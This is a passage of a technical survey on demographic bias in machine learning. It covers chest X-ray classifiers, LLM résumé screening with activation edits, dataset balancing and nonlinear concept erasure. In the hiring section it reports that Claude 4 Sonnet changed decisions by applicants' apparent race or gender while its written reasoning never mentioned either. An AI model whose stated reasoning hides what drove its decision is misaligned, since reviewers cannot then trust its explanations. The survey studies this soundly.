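The classifiers often missed a larger share of cases in groups with lower false positive rates. Among MIMIC-CXR patients under 40, the median false positive rate was 13% for Hispanic patients and 28% for white patients, while the classifiers missed 50% of cases among Hispanic patients and 30% among white patients. This would be expected if one group's scores were lower throughout, making the same threshold stricter for that group.

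When the hospitals' data were combined, however, 40 of the 117 classifiers ranked patients significantly more accurately in some racial groups than in others. The hospitals treat different mixes of patients, so part of the apparent difference between races is a difference between hospitals.

Lotfinia and colleagues also trained 22 encoders of their own, some of them on equal numbers of X-rays from each of five racial categories. Within hospitals, the false positive rates of the groups differed by a median of 9.6 points for these race-balanced encoders, 8.9 for encoders trained on the natural mix of patients, and 9.3 for an encoder with random weights. Learning to represent race during training therefore can't be the main cause of the gap. The experiment doesn't test joint balancing, because the researchers balanced the images only by race, not jointly by race and disease, and fitted the final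 classifiers on unbalanced data. It also doesn't show that the classifiers ignore race, since Glocker and colleagues could predict race even from random features.

The finding about ranking also has limits, because some difference between the best and worst AUROC will arise by chance among four racial groups of different sizes. In MIMIC-CXR, the median difference was 0.060, and chance alone would produce about 0.046. Only a difference above roughly 0.082 would have counted as significant, so moderate real differences could have gone undetected. The same calculation suggests that chance may account for much of the average AUROC gap of 0.069 that Kim and colleagues reported between four racial groups in MIMIC-CXR, which they took as a real disparity that removing race could not explain.

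If the problem lies in the threshold, a hospital can correct it without retraining the model by choosing a separate threshold for each group. This requires knowing each patient's race and treating patients with the same score differently. Lotfinia and colleagues suggest looking at the thresholds first, though they did not test this correction.

A network trained to produce equal outcomes across groups may learn to use race or gender without being told to. Lohaus, Kleindessner and colleagues (2022), in *Are Two Heads the Same as One?*, studied networks trained to satisfy demographic parity. The more strongly they enforced parity, the more accurately they could recover race or gender from inside the network.

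In the unbalanced cooking photographs from the beginning, 60% of the women and 20% of the men are cooking. To predict "cooking" equally often for both, a network has to raise men's scores or lower women's. It can do this most efficiently if it recognises who is a man, so training for equal outcomes favours encoding gender.

Lohaus and colleagues made the mechanism explicit by giving a network two outputs, one for the task and one for the protected attribute:

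fair score = task score + λ · attribute score

Both outputs are weighted sums of the same hidden representation, so they can be added into a single weighted sum, and the combined network looks like an ordinary one with a single output. Its decisions closely matched those of networks trained for fairness in the usual way. Lohaus and colleagues argued that both kinds of network treat people differently because of their group, and that this would often be unlawful in the United States. Fair outcomes are therefore not evidence that a model ignores the attribute. The Gate method in Shen and colleagues' comparison also treated people differently by group, but it received each person's group explicitly as an input.

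### Hiring decisions

Testing whether a model uses the gender or race it encodes is easier with language models, because an experimenter can change a single name in a text and nothing else. In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, Karvonen and Marks (2025) gave models real information technology résumés, varied the names to suggest a Black or white, male or female applicant, and asked whether to interview the applicant. Every prompt also told the model not to discriminate, in one of four wordings.

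With a simple prompt, the interview rates of Black and white applicants differed by less than two percentage points for all four open models. Karvonen and Marks then added realistic details, such as the company's name, its location and text about its culture from its careers page. With Meta's details, the gap for Mistral Small 24B rose from 2 to 11 points. GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash developed gaps of 6 to 9 points.

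Whenever bias appeared, it favoured Black over white applicants and women over men. The bias was about as large after Karvonen and Marks deleted the passages in Meta's text that praise diversity, so those passages don't seem to explain its direction. Asking the commercial models to reason in writing before answering removed the bias in one setting, but it returned when the prompt told them to accept only the top 10% of applicants. In one test, Claude 4 Sonnet changed its decision on 63 résumés when the applicant's apparent race or gender changed, but its written reasoning never mentioned either.

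To see whether they could prevent this from inside, Karvonen and Marks edited the representations of the four open models:

1. Run the model on short artificial decision scenarios in which the person belongs to one group or the other, and average its representations for each group at every layer.
2. Subtract one average from the other, divide each number in the result by its standard deviation, and scale the result to length 1. This gives a direction u for race and another for gender.
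3. Find the midpoint b between the two groups' averages along u.
4. While the model reads a résumé, replace each representation v with v − (u·v − b)u, for both directions, at every layer and every token (a word or part of a word).

After the edit, every applicant's representation has the same value along u. Setting that value to the midpoint does less damage than setting it to zero, which left the Gemma-3 models unable to give valid answers.

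The edit reduced the gaps in interview rates to less than one point in most cases and to less than 2.5 points in all. It also worked when the résumés gave no names but mentioned an alumni network at either a historically Black institution (Howard or Morehouse) or Georgetown or Emory. Where the models had shown no bias, their average acceptance rate changed by at most 1.8 points. Scores on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test of general ability, fell only a little in two models and more in the others.

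| Model | MMLU before | MMLU after |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral Small 24B | 79.9% | 79.8% |
| Gemma-2 27B | 75.7% | 75.2% |
| Gemma-3 27B | 77.3% | 76.2% |
| Gemma-3 12B | 73.2% | 69.5% |

After the edit, a linear classifier may still be able to detect race and gender. By the theorem behind LEACE, ruling this out requires equal group means, and dividing by the standard deviations in step 2 turns u away from the line between the means. Suppose the two groups differ by 1 in each of two numbers, whose standard deviations are 1 and 2. Then u points along (2, 1), and after the edit the groups still differ by −0.2 in the first number and 0.4 in the second. A probe could use this difference to tell the groups apart. The models' hiring decisions evidently depended little on any such difference.

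This is better evidence of use than anything from the X-ray studies, because changing the name changed the decision and neutralising two directions largely removed that effect. The directions may also carry information other than race and gender, as Kumar and colleagues showed for directions found by probes. But the directions came from artificial scenarios and still worked on real résumés and company descriptions, so an accidental side effect is less likely.

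The experiment also partly reconciles the two positions in the X-ray dispute. With the simple prompt, the models largely ignored what the names suggest, so a model can encode race without acting on it, as Glocker and colleagues argued. But adding a few paragraphs about the employer was enough to make the models use that information. The best reason to worry about encoding is that a model that passes a fairness test may still hold an attribute that it will use in another setting.

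These models were trained on text that nobody had balanced by race or gender. Names, jobs and judgements go together in that text, so linking them helped the models predict it. The results don't show whether a network trained on balanced data would use an attribute that it still encodes when such links don't improve its predictions.

### What else an edit changes

In *Tracing the Latent Threads*, Hu, Li and Gao (2026) looked for individual neurons that carry race. They trained linear probes for race and ethnicity on three language models with seven or eight billion parameters, then searched the last four layers for neurons whose output points in the same direction as the probe. Many neurons matched, and they stood for different things, including names of groups, countries, languages and surnames. Some were linked to slavery or colonial rule.

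Hu and colleagues asked the models to identify a patient's race from sentences in clinical notes that hint at the patient's background, for example by mentioning an interpreter. Llama-3.1-8B labelled 395 of 537 white patients as Asian. Reversing and amplifying the signal of neurons for explicit racial terms corrected about 80% of the retested errors. Neurons tied to countries and languages had less effect, even though the ones for Asian countries were more active in Llama, so a neuron's activity is a poor guide to its influence on the answer.

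Hu and colleagues concluded that representing race is not a problem in itself, and that bias comes from how a model uses the representation. Their experiment supports this only in part. The task was to name the patient's race, which a model can hardly do without using racial features. They acknowledge that they did not test whether the same neurons affect a diagnosis or treatment. The correction rates for the other two models are also uncertain, because each model's most common type of error occurred only 27 times for Qwen2.5-7B and 16 times for Mistral-7B.

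*Locating and Controlling Implicit Personalization in Large Language Models* (Yan, Wu and Le, 2026) uses a task that doesn't ask about race. A user chats with a model, drops hints such as a mention of Kwanzaa, and then asks for five films. Yan and colleagues compared each conversation with a neutral version. In all five models tested, when the hints suggested that the user was Black, the more they changed the model's representation, the more they changed its recommendations.

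In Qwen3-8B, removing the direction associated with race while the model was answering lowered the share of recommended films associated with the user's race by up to 13 percentage points. Removing a random direction made almost no difference. Removing the race direction often worked better than telling the model to ignore demographics, an instruction that sometimes made Mistral-7B's recommendations more stereotyped.

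These figures come from the strongest setting, which subtracts five times the component along the direction. Subtracting the component once would remove it, so subtracting it five times leaves a component four times as large as the original, pointing the opposite way. The experiment therefore shows that the direction can influence the recommendations, but not what the model would recommend without information about race.

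The edits were also imprecise. Yan and colleagues tried to remove the influence of one attribute from conversations that hinted at two, such as race and age. Films associated with the target attribute became significantly rarer in only seven of 18 cases, and the other attribute's influence stayed the same in only three of those seven.

Switching off neurons can increase bias. In *Fairness Pruning*, Martra, Martínez Cámara and Ureña López (2026) looked for neurons that respond differently when a prompt contains, for example, "Christian" instead of "Muslim". Setting as many as 40 of them to zero in a small Llama model preserved 99.5% of its general performance on average, but bias rose in some cases and fell in others. They had chosen neurons only by how much each one responded, so they included some that push towards a stereotype and some that push against it.

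These edits can remove useful behavior along with stereotypes. Yan and colleagues point out that a child who asks for films should get ones suitable for children, and that removing the age direction could take away that protection.

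## When balancing works and when it fails, 2022 to 2024

Wang and colleagues suspected that their classifiers still revealed gender after balancing because they relied on unlabelled things in the pictures, such as children. Later work largely supports this guess, but also shows that balancing works on some tasks and explains why.

### Children in the kitchen

Take 400 balanced photographs, 100 for each combination of gender and cooking. Some of them also show a child, which nobody has labelled.

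| Photographs | With a child | Without a child |
|---|---|---|
| Women cooking | 60 | 40 |
| Men cooking | 40 | 60 |
| Women not cooking | 30 | 70 |
| Men not cooking | 10 | 90 |

Children appear in 50% of the cooking photographs and 20% of the others, so a network can lower its loss by treating a child as a sign of cooking. If it uses only the presence of children, it predicts "cooking" for 90 of the 200 women (45%) and 50 of the 200 men (25%) without inferring anyone's gender. Someone who sees only these predictions and guesses "woman" for cooking and "man" otherwise gets 90 women and 150 men right, or 60% of everybody. Applied to the true labels, the same rule is right 50% of the time. The network also violates equalised odds, because it recognises 60% of the women who are cooking but only 40% of the men who are.

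Deleting photographs until children appear equally often with women and men wouldn't solve the problem. Children would still be a sign of cooking, so the network would still use them, and in new photographs they would still appear more often with women. Removing the incentive would require children to be equally common in photographs with and without cooking. Someone would first have to label the children, then repeat the labeling and balancing for every other such cue.

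### Gender cues in the rest of the picture

In *Gender Artifacts in Visual Datasets*, Meister, Zhao and colleagues found many such cues in COCO and OpenImages, another large collection of everyday photographs. They hid parts of each photograph, trained a ResNet-50 to predict the person's perceived gender from what was left, and tested it on photographs altered in the same way. For the body points, object lists and average colours in the table, they used or added simpler classifiers. The figures are AUROCs.

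| What the classifier received | COCO | OpenImages |
|---|---|---|
| Whole photograph | 0.93 | 0.81 |
| Everything except the face | 0.92 | 0.80 |
| Person on a black background | 0.93 | – |
| Surroundings, person blacked out along the outline | 0.80 | – |
| Surroundings, person hidden by a box | 0.71 | 0.63 |
| Silhouette only | 0.75 | – |
| Positions of 17 points on the body | 0.65 | – |
| The box only | 0.58 | 0.62 |
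| List of labelled objects | 0.75 | 0.63 |
| Average red, green and blue | 0.58 | 0.59 |

The average colour of a photograph, given as three numbers, is enough to predict gender better than chance. Meister and colleagues think this is because many of the men are on grassy sports fields, while many of the women appear close up and tend to have lighter skin. Women fill 18% of the picture on average and men 13%. Posture also helps predict gender, since the body points still gave an AUROC of 0.58 after the researchers centred every figure and scaled it to the same size. Ten object labels picked at random from COCO's 80 also gave an AUROC of 0.58.

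The encoder's earlier training on photographs of people doesn't explain these results. An encoder pretrained on a collection without any people reached 0.90 on whole COCO photographs and 0.69 when a box hid the person. The cues also appear in more than one collection, since a classifier trained on the surroundings in COCO photographs reached 0.61 on those in OpenImages.

In the appendix to *Gender Artifacts in Visual Datasets*, the researchers repeated the COCO tests with equal numbers of women and men, and no AUROC changed by more than 0.02. They balanced the data by group, not jointly, but the joint balancing that Wang and colleagues used evens out only the 80 labelled objects, one at a time. It isn't designed to even out colour, posture or camera distance.

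A cue of this kind leaks gender into a model's predictions only if the model uses the cue, as the network in the cooking example used the presence of children. Meister and colleagues acknowledge that a cue's existence doesn't show that a model trained for another task will learn it, or that it does harm. Their results also make a successful gender probe harder to interpret, because the probe may be detecting things like lawns and kitchens rather than gender.

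Meister and colleagues argue that removing gender from photographs also removes much of the scene that an object classifier needs. They examined the masks that Wang and colleagues' adversarial method draws over photographs and found that 77% of the hidden pixels were background. But background makes up most of a typical photograph, so even a random mask would hide mostly background. Better evidence is that the method hid about a fifth of all background pixels. Meister and colleagues recommend that researchers stop trying to make models blind to gender and use methods that take it into account, such as separate classifiers for each group.

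### Three parts of an input

Schrouff and colleagues also worked out a condition under which joint balancing is enough. They divide the input into three parts according to cause and effect:

- The *label part* is causally connected with the label but not with the attribute. In a photograph of someone cooking, this could be a pan on a stove.
- The *attribute part* is connected with the attribute but not with the label, such as a beard.
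- The *entangled part* is connected with both, such as clothes for cooking if men and women choose different ones.

The aim is a model that uses only the label part, so that its error rate stays the same if the link between label and attribute grows stronger or weaker, for example when a company starts using the model in another country.

Joint balancing leads to such a model if two things are true of the original data. Within each group, the attribute and entangled parts must be unrelated to the label and to the label part. Within each label, the label part must be unrelated to the attribute. To see why this is enough, write u for the label part and r for the other two parts together. Under these conditions, Bayes' rule gives

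P(Y | u, r) ∝ P(Y) · P(u | Y) · Σ_z P(r | z) P(z | Y).

The sum depends on the label because group proportions differ between labels, so r helps to predict Y on the original data. Joint balancing replaces P(z | Y) with P(z), which makes the sum the same for every label. The sum then cancels out, and the best prediction depends on u alone.

The condition does not hold for children. Among women, children appear twice as often with cooking as without it, so their presence helps predict the label even when gender is known.

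The theorem concerns the best possible predictor, which a trained network may not reach. It also doesn't imply that the attribute disappears from the hidden representation, since a network can keep features that don't affect its predictions.

### Four tests

Schrouff and colleagues tested the theory on data they had altered themselves, so that they knew how the label, attribute and input were connected. In the simplest case, a small network had to decide whether a handwritten digit was below 5. The researchers replaced the top of each image with red or blue noise, and the colour served as the protected attribute. In the skewed training set, 95% of the low digits and 10% of the high ones were red.

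In the table, "no link" means test data in which the attribute is unrelated to the label, and "worst combination" means accuracy on the combination of label and attribute with the most errors. The probe is linear and uses the last hidden layer, and chance is about 0.5. The last column gives the average difference between the groups' outputs within each label. Equalised odds requires this difference to be zero.

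| Training data | Accuracy, data like the training set | Accuracy, no link | Worst combination | Probe | Equalised-odds gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits, skewed | 0.937 | 0.717 | 0.380 | 0.996 | 0.539 |
| Digits, balanced | 0.871 | 0.880 | 0.836 | 0.486 | 0.018 |
| Reviews, balanced by label | 0.658 | 0.558 | 0.092 | 0.690 | 0.542 |
| Reviews, jointly balanced | 0.574 | 0.583 | 0.399 | 0.545 | 0.060 |
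| Digits with a cross, balanced | 0.769 | 0.647 | 0.555 | 0.665 | 0.094 |
| Digits with entangled colour, balanced | 0.903 | 0.672 | 0.000 | 0.881 | 0.554 |

On plain digits, balancing almost closed the gap, and the probe could no longer detect the colour at all. This is the clearest case in this literature of a balanced network that lost the attribute. The network's small size may have helped, since its last convolutional layer had only nine channels, which left little room for information it didn't need.

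In the review experiment, a language model predicted from the text of an Amazon review whether readers had found it helpful. The attribute was a meaningless ending added to common words, so that "the" became "thexxxx" or "theyyyy". Cause and effect run in the opposite direction from digit recognition, because the text influences the votes, whereas a digit determines what its image looks like. Joint balancing made the model much fairer. Schrouff and colleagues also report a large drop in accuracy, from 0.658 to 0.574, but these figures come from different test data. When tested on the same data, in which the endings were not linked to helpfulness, the jointly balanced model was slightly more accurate.

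The researchers added a green cross on the left or right of each digit, correlated with both label and colour, and balanced the data only for label and colour. The network relied on the cross, much as the network in the cooking example relied on children. Its accuracy fell from 0.769 to 0.647 when the cross no longer matched the label, and the probe could again detect the colour.

**Entangled colour.** In the last case, the noise was blue if the digit was high, the attribute was 1, or both, and red otherwise. Suppose label and attribute are independent and each is 1 half the time. Blue then occurs in three of the four equally likely combinations, and two of those three have a high digit. A model that uses only the colour therefore gives blue images a 2/3 probability of being high and red images a probability of 0. When the attribute is 1, the image is always blue, so the average prediction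 is 2/3. When the attribute is 0, the image is blue half the time, so the average is 1/3. The average predictions differ by group even though the data are balanced.

The accuracy was 0.000 because no high digit was red in training, so the network learned to treat red digits as low. In the test data, the colour depended only on the attribute, and the network got every red high digit wrong. The test is harsh because it includes a combination of digit and colour that the training data lacked.

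### Why a penalty can hurt

If balancing is not enough, an obvious next step is to add a penalty that pushes the model's outputs to be the same for both groups. Schrouff and colleagues used the *maximum mean discrepancy* (MMD), which measures how far apart two distributions are. Take a large family F of functions of limited size, average each function over the outputs for each group, and find the one whose two averages differ most:

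MMD = max over f in F of | E[f(output) | Z = 1] − E[f(output) | Z = 0] |

If the family of functions is rich enough, the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) is zero only when the two distributions are identical. Training then minimises the usual loss plus a multiple of the MMD.

For the digits, Schrouff and colleagues compared the groups within each label. The penalty made little difference in the plain case and greatly improved accuracy on the worst combination in the entangled case. With the green cross, it reduced that accuracy to chance. They think the network ended up using only the cross.

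With the reviews, balancing itself interfered with the penalty. Suppose there are 400 reviews, half of them well written, and each half is split evenly between ending A and ending B. Ending A happens to mark popular products, whose reviews get more votes.

| Reviews | Helpful | Not helpful |
|---|---|---|
| Well written, A | 90 | 10 |
| Badly written, A | 50 | 50 |
| Well written, B | 50 | 50 |
| Badly written, B | 10 | 90 |

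Before balancing, half of the reviews with each ending are well written, so a penalty that makes the outputs independent of the ending still lets the model use writing quality. Joint balancing gives the same total weight to helpful A reviews (140), helpful B reviews (60), unhelpful A reviews (60) and unhelpful B reviews (140). Most of the helpful B reviews were voted helpful because they are well written, and they now count for more. After weighting, about 60% of the B reviews and 40% of the A reviews are well written. Writing quality now predicts the ending, so the same penalty discourages the model from using it.

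The experiment's results matched this analysis. On the original reviews, a medium or strong penalty kept accuracy steady no matter how closely the ending matched the label in the test data. On the balanced reviews, a medium penalty made accuracy less steady, and the models were less accurate overall. Balancing can create links that were not there before, so it is not the same as removing the link from the process that produced the data.

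### Blond hair in CelebA

With real photographs, nobody knows how the label, the attribute and the picture are connected. Schrouff and colleagues trained networks to recognise blond hair in CelebA, a collection of celebrity portraits, with perceived gender as the attribute. About half of the women in their data were blond, compared with 7% of the men. Their balanced training set had 4,096 photographs, and they tested every network on balanced photographs.

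| Training | Accuracy | Worst combination | Gender probe | Equalised-odds gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original data | 0.791 | 0.314 | 0.868 | 0.243 |
| Balanced data | 0.839 | 0.674 | 0.709 | 0.125 |
| Balanced data, pretrained on ImageNet | 0.874 | 0.726 | 0.740 | 0.111 |
| Original data with MMD penalty | 0.813 | 0.146 | 0.630 | 0.001 |

Balancing more than doubled accuracy on the worst combination and halved the gap. But the probe's advantage over chance fell by less than half, and transformers with 17 million to 690 million parameters also encoded gender after balanced training. Balancing worked less well here than on the plain digits, where it removed the attribute, but better than on the 2018 photographs, where it hardly helped.

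The researchers looked for the cause by elimination. Pretraining improved accuracy but did little to narrow the gap, so a poor representation was probably not the main problem. With the MMD penalty, which had helped with the digits, accuracy on the worst combination fell sharply. The penalty should have helped here too if gender and hair colour were entangled in the pictures, so this result suggested another confounder. They found no obvious candidate among CelebA's other labels.

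This diagnosis is tentative, because the last row of the table also fits a network that labels almost nobody blond. Such a network would treat both genders alike and miss most blond people of either gender. The row also shows the risk of judging a model by its equalised-odds gap alone.

### A billion images with captions

Balancing is harder for models such as CLIP, which learn from images and their captions instead of a fixed set of labels. Alabdulmohsin, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *CLIP the Bias*, trained more than 150 such models, each on a billion image-caption pairs, to find out how much balancing helps. They distinguish two problems. *Representation bias* is a general preference for one group, as when a model scores "man" as a better match than "woman" for pictures with no evidence of either. *Association bias* is a link between a group and something else, such as an occupation.

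Their balancing method gives each pair a weight q. Let s be 1 if the pair shows or mentions a woman, π the desired share of women, and y 1 if a given occupation appears. The method looks for weights that bring two averages close to zero:

E[q · (s − π)] and E[q · (s − π) · y].

The first condition sets the overall share of women to π, and the second sets the share among pairs with that occupation to π as well. The researchers used the weights to decide which pairs to keep, and could keep about 90% of them. They took gender and occupation from the image and the caption separately, and balanced every combination of the two sources. Otherwise, captions about doctors could be linked to the gender of the person in the picture even if neither source was skewed by itself.

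They also tried to deal with cues like the children in the kitchen. A model may still associate pilots with men after balancing, because cockpits look like machines and machines appear with men elsewhere in the data. So they made a second version of the balanced data, in which they removed the correlation between gender and 42 other things suggested by a language model, such as briefcases, tools and cars.

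The extra conditions reduced representation bias but made association bias worse than simple balancing did, probably because the method could not meet all of them at once. Representation bias depended mainly on the last data the model saw, even when that data made up only a tenth of its training. Association bias changed gradually with the amount of balanced data, regardless of whether the model saw it first or last. Alabdulmohsin and colleagues therefore recommend using balanced data from the start instead of only for fine-tuning.

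They then trained SigLIP, a newer model of the same type, on ten billion examples, after discarding pairs with poorly matching captions. They showed it a photograph of a man and one of a woman, asked which person had a certain occupation, and recorded how much more often it chose one gender. For the most skewed occupation, balancing reduced this difference from 38.8 to 29.9 points on one set of faces, from 38.2 to 33.7 on another, and from 28.4 to 20.5 on everyday scenes. With a difference of 29.9 points, the model still chose one gender 65% of the time. The balanced model was also slightly better at classifying images and matching them with captions. Balancing had made the earlier models worse at matching because it removed many pictures of people.

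Models trained on balanced data were not significantly worse at telling men from women. Alabdulmohsin and colleagues consider this desirable, since a model that could not tell them apart might confuse "father" with "mother" in a caption. The result is also expected, because training on captions that mention men and women directly rewards a model for recognising gender.

### The case for balancing text

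Han, Baldwin and Cohn (2021) argued in *Balancing out Bias* that researchers working on text had neglected balancing in favour of removing attributes from representations. They tested balancing on Bias in Bios and on the dialect tweets with an 80/20 skew. The gap in the tables is again the root mean square of the true-positive-rate gaps, here in percentage points.

| Training biographies | Number | Accuracy | Gap |
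|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 257,000 | 82.3% | 16.0 |
| Women and men weighted equally overall | 257,000 | 82.3% | 15.6 |
| Equal within each profession, by weighting | 257,000 | 75.7% | 13.9 |
| Equal within each profession, by discarding | 37,000 | 79.4% | 9.7 |
| All professions and genders equal, by weighting | 257,000 | 74.7% | 7.4 |
| All professions and genders equal, by discarding | 5,000 | 66.1% | 10.9 |

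Balancing the overall numbers of women and men did almost nothing, because it left the link between gender and profession in place. Breaking that link helped in every case but reduced accuracy. Discarding six out of seven biographies to break it worked better than keeping and weighting them all, but discarding nearly all of them to make the professions equally common as well was a poor choice.

Balancing improved both fairness and accuracy on the tweets. The Gate model, which takes each tweet's dialect as an input, has one encoder for all tweets and another for each dialect.

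| Method, dialect tweets | Accuracy | Gap | Training time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 71.6% | 31.0 | 1 |
| INLP | 68.5% | 33.8 | 14 |
| One adversary | 74.3% | 22.2 | 36 |
| Three diverse adversaries | 74.5% | 18.5 | 109 |
| Balancing by weights | 74.0% | 21.5 | 1 |
| Gate, skewed data | 64.8% | 65.2 | 1 |
| Gate, balanced data | 74.9% | 13.8 | 1 |

Balancing did about as well as a single adversary in a small fraction of the time. The two Gate rows differ in their training data. When dialect predicted sentiment in that data, the network relied on it and the gap more than doubled. When the data were balanced, the gap was smaller than with any method that tried to hide dialect. For these tweets, whether dialect predicted sentiment in the training data mattered more than whether the network had information about dialect.

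Without the Gate, balancing still left a gap of 21.5 points. Han and colleagues reduced it to 11.3 by training on data mildly skewed in the opposite direction, and accuracy was 74.5%. They chose the amount of skew using the test results, so the figure is probably somewhat optimistic. Balancing may not have been enough because the frozen DeepMoji encoder had itself been trained on unbalanced data.

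They also combined balancing with removal methods and concluded that the two complement each other. Balancing clearly helped INLP, cutting its gap on the tweets from 33.8 to 15.7 points and raising accuracy from 68.5% to 72.3%. With the diverse adversaries, the benefit depended on how the data were balanced. Discarding tweets cut the gap from 18.5 to 14.3 points but lowered accuracy by 2.3 points, while weighting them barely changed either figure.

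## Removing an attribute against nonlinear classifiers, 2022 to 2026

LEACE gives every group the same mean representation, which stops linear classifiers from predicting the group but not nonlinear ones. To see what a stronger edit has to do, suppose a representation consists of two numbers, and the eight combinations of profession and gender in the table are equally common.

| Profession | Women | Men |
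|---|---|---|
| Doctor | (1, 0) | (3, 0) |
| Nurse | (−1, 0) | (−3, 0) |
| Teacher | (0, 1) | (0, 3) |
| Lawyer | (0, −1) | (0, −3) |

In a two-dimensional example, the representations of women lie close to the origin and those of men form a ring around them. Both groups have a mean of (0, 0), so LEACE changes nothing and no linear classifier beats a constant guess. But |x₁| + |x₂| is 1 for every woman and 3 for every man, so a nonlinear classifier can tell them apart.

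The ideal edit divides each pair of numbers by its distance from the centre. Men and women of the same profession then land on the same point, and the direction still identifies the profession. No projection can do this. For example, keeping only x₁ leaves the women at 1, −1, 0 and 0 and the men at 3, −3, 0 and 0. This still shows the gender of doctors and nurses, and it makes teachers and lawyers indistinguishable from each other.

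### Kernel erasure

In *Kernelized Concept Erasure*, Ravfogel, Vargas and colleagues (2022) applied R-LACE, the game between a linear classifier and a projection, to a longer list of features. A *kernel* measures how similar two representations are, and equals the dot product of their longer lists. The list for the polynomial kernel of degree 2 includes x₁² and x₂². In the example, these add up to 1 for women and 9 for men, so a linear classifier can separate the groups using the longer list, and a projection of that list can prevent this.

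The computation needed for an exact solution would grow with the fourth power of the number of examples, so the researchers approximated each kernel with 1,024 features. The game also produces edited features rather than the representation itself, so they trained a second network to output a representation whose features are as close as possible to the edited ones.

The edit to remove gender was tested with five kernels and two mixtures of kernels on GloVe vectors for male- and female-associated words. Before the edit, classifiers using any of these kernels predicted gender with more than 99% accuracy. Afterwards, classifiers with the same kernel and settings as the edit averaged between 49% and 75%. But a network with one hidden layer still reached 97%, whichever kernel the edit had used. A polynomial classifier also recovered gender with 98% accuracy from words edited with a polynomial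 kernel, when its settings differed from those of the edit.

For example, suppose all women are at distance 1 from the centre, while half the men are at the centre and half at distance √2, with directions evenly spread. The average squared distance is 1 in both groups, so a linear classifier on the degree-2 features learns nothing about gender. A classifier with a degree-4 kernel can also use (x₁² + x₂² − 1)², which is 0 for every woman and 1 for every man.

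Ravfogel and colleagues hypothesised that the right kernel might fully remove gender, but found no such kernel. In a test, the nonlinear kernels also did no better than the linear one at reducing the association between names and words for science and art. All of them roughly halved it.

### Spreading the groups out, or matching them

Basu Roy Chowdhury and Chaturvedi (2022), in *Learning Fair Representations via Rate-Distortion Maximization*, trained a network to rewrite the representations so that members of the same group have as little in common as possible. Their method, FaRM, uses a formula for the number of bits it takes to store a vector with precision ε:

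R = ½ log₂ det(I + (d/ε²)·S)

Here d is the number of dimensions and S is the average of xxᵀ over the vectors x. R is large when the vectors spread out in many directions. FaRM maximises the sum of R over all vectors and the average R within groups. It also gives all vectors the same length, so they lie on a sphere. If each group covers the whole sphere, the groups overlap. A second version, for a known task, also minimises the task loss, and rewards spread within groups while penalising overall spread.

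FaRM has a weakness because R depends on the vectors only through S. Suppose the women are at (1, 0), (−1, 0), (0, 1) and (0, −1), and the men are halfway between them on the same circle, at (±0.71, ±0.71). S is the same for both groups and as spread out as possible, so FaRM's objective is at its maximum. But |x₁| + |x₂| is 1 for women and about 1.41 for men, so a nonlinear classifier can still tell them apart.

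*Robust Concept Erasure via Kernelized Rate-Distortion Maximization* (2023) introduced KRaM, which uses kernels to extend the idea behind FaRM. *Fundamental Limits of Perfect Concept Erasure* (2025) compares FaRM, KRaM, INLP and LEACE on artificial three-dimensional data. FaRM and KRaM hid the attribute well, but squeezed the representations into a small region and lost much of the other information. INLP and LEACE kept that information but leaked the attribute.

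Saillenfest and Lemberger (2025), in *Nonlinear Concept Erasure*, object that erasure should be irreversible, but FaRM and KRaM learn functions that are invertible in principle. Their method, LEOPARD, goes back to projections. It searches for the orthogonal projection onto r dimensions that makes the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) between the groups as small as possible. With a Gaussian kernel, the MMD is zero only if the groups have identical distributions, so LEOPARD would detect the difference between the two sets of points on the circle. A smaller r removes more of the attribute but also more of the other information. Because a small MMD doesn't guarantee equal means, a second version applies LEACE first.

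LEOPARD assumes that all information about the attribute lies in a set of directions that a projection can remove. In the ring example, every direction carries information about gender, so LEOPARD could hide gender only by removing every direction.

### Measuring dependence

The two most recent methods use the *Hilbert–Schmidt independence criterion* (HSIC), which measures the dependence between a representation R and an attribute Z. It is based on the covariance of f(R) and g(Z), where f and g are smooth functions. If R and Z are independent, this covariance is zero for every choice of f and g. HSIC takes the largest covariance that any pair of functions of limited size can reach, then the largest among pairs orthogonal to the first, and so on, and adds up the squares of these covariances. With a Gaussian kernel, the sum is zero only if R and Z are independent.

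Nobody has to search for these functions, because a formula gives the total directly from n examples:

HSIC ≈ (1/n²) · Σᵢⱼ K̃ᵢⱼ L̃ᵢⱼ

K contains the similarity of every pair of representations, L contains the similarity of every pair of attributes (say 1 for the same group and 0 otherwise), and the tildes mean that both tables have been centred so that every row and column averages zero. For two groups of equal size, the formula reduces to

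HSIC = ⅛ · (average similarity among women + average similarity among men − 2 · average similarity between a woman and a man).

In the ring example, if the similarity of two points at distance d is e^(−d²/2), the three averages are 0.47, 0.25 and 0.04, so HSIC is 0.08. After the ideal edit, all three are 0.47 and HSIC is zero. If the similarity is a plain dot product, all three averages are zero even before the edit, so HSIC does not detect gender at all.

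The expression in brackets is the square of the MMD, so with two groups, HSIC and LEOPARD's criterion measure the same thing. The newer methods differ in how they change the representation and how they preserve the rest of it.

### Obliviator

Akbari, Afshari and Boddeti (2026), in *Obliviator Reveals the Cost of Nonlinear Guardedness in Concept Erasure*, remove the attribute gradually. Each round of their method starts from the current representation X′ and works like this:

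1. Train a small network that turns X′ into a new representation R. Its loss is HSIC(R,Z) − a·HSIC(R,X) − b·HSIC(R,X′) − c·HSIC(R,Y), where X is the original representation and a, b and c are weights. The first term removes the attribute and the others preserve information. The "supervised" version includes the last term, which needs task labels, and the "unsupervised" version drops it.
2. Search for functions of R that vary as closely as possible with X, X′ and, if available, Y, but have zero covariance with the attribute. This is an eigenvalue problem, so it has an exact solution.
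3. Use the values of the best functions as the input to the next round.

The second step makes task information easier to find before the next round of removal. Using several rounds also matters. When Akbari and colleagues trained a single network with the same loss, accuracy on gender and profession fell at first and then oscillated without reaching full erasure, even with four hidden layers.

Keeping the original representation, X, in the loss is useful even when task labels are available. HSIC sums many separate dependencies between two variables, and optimising only the total tends to lose the weak ones. A dependency that is weak when measured against the task label may be stronger when measured against X.

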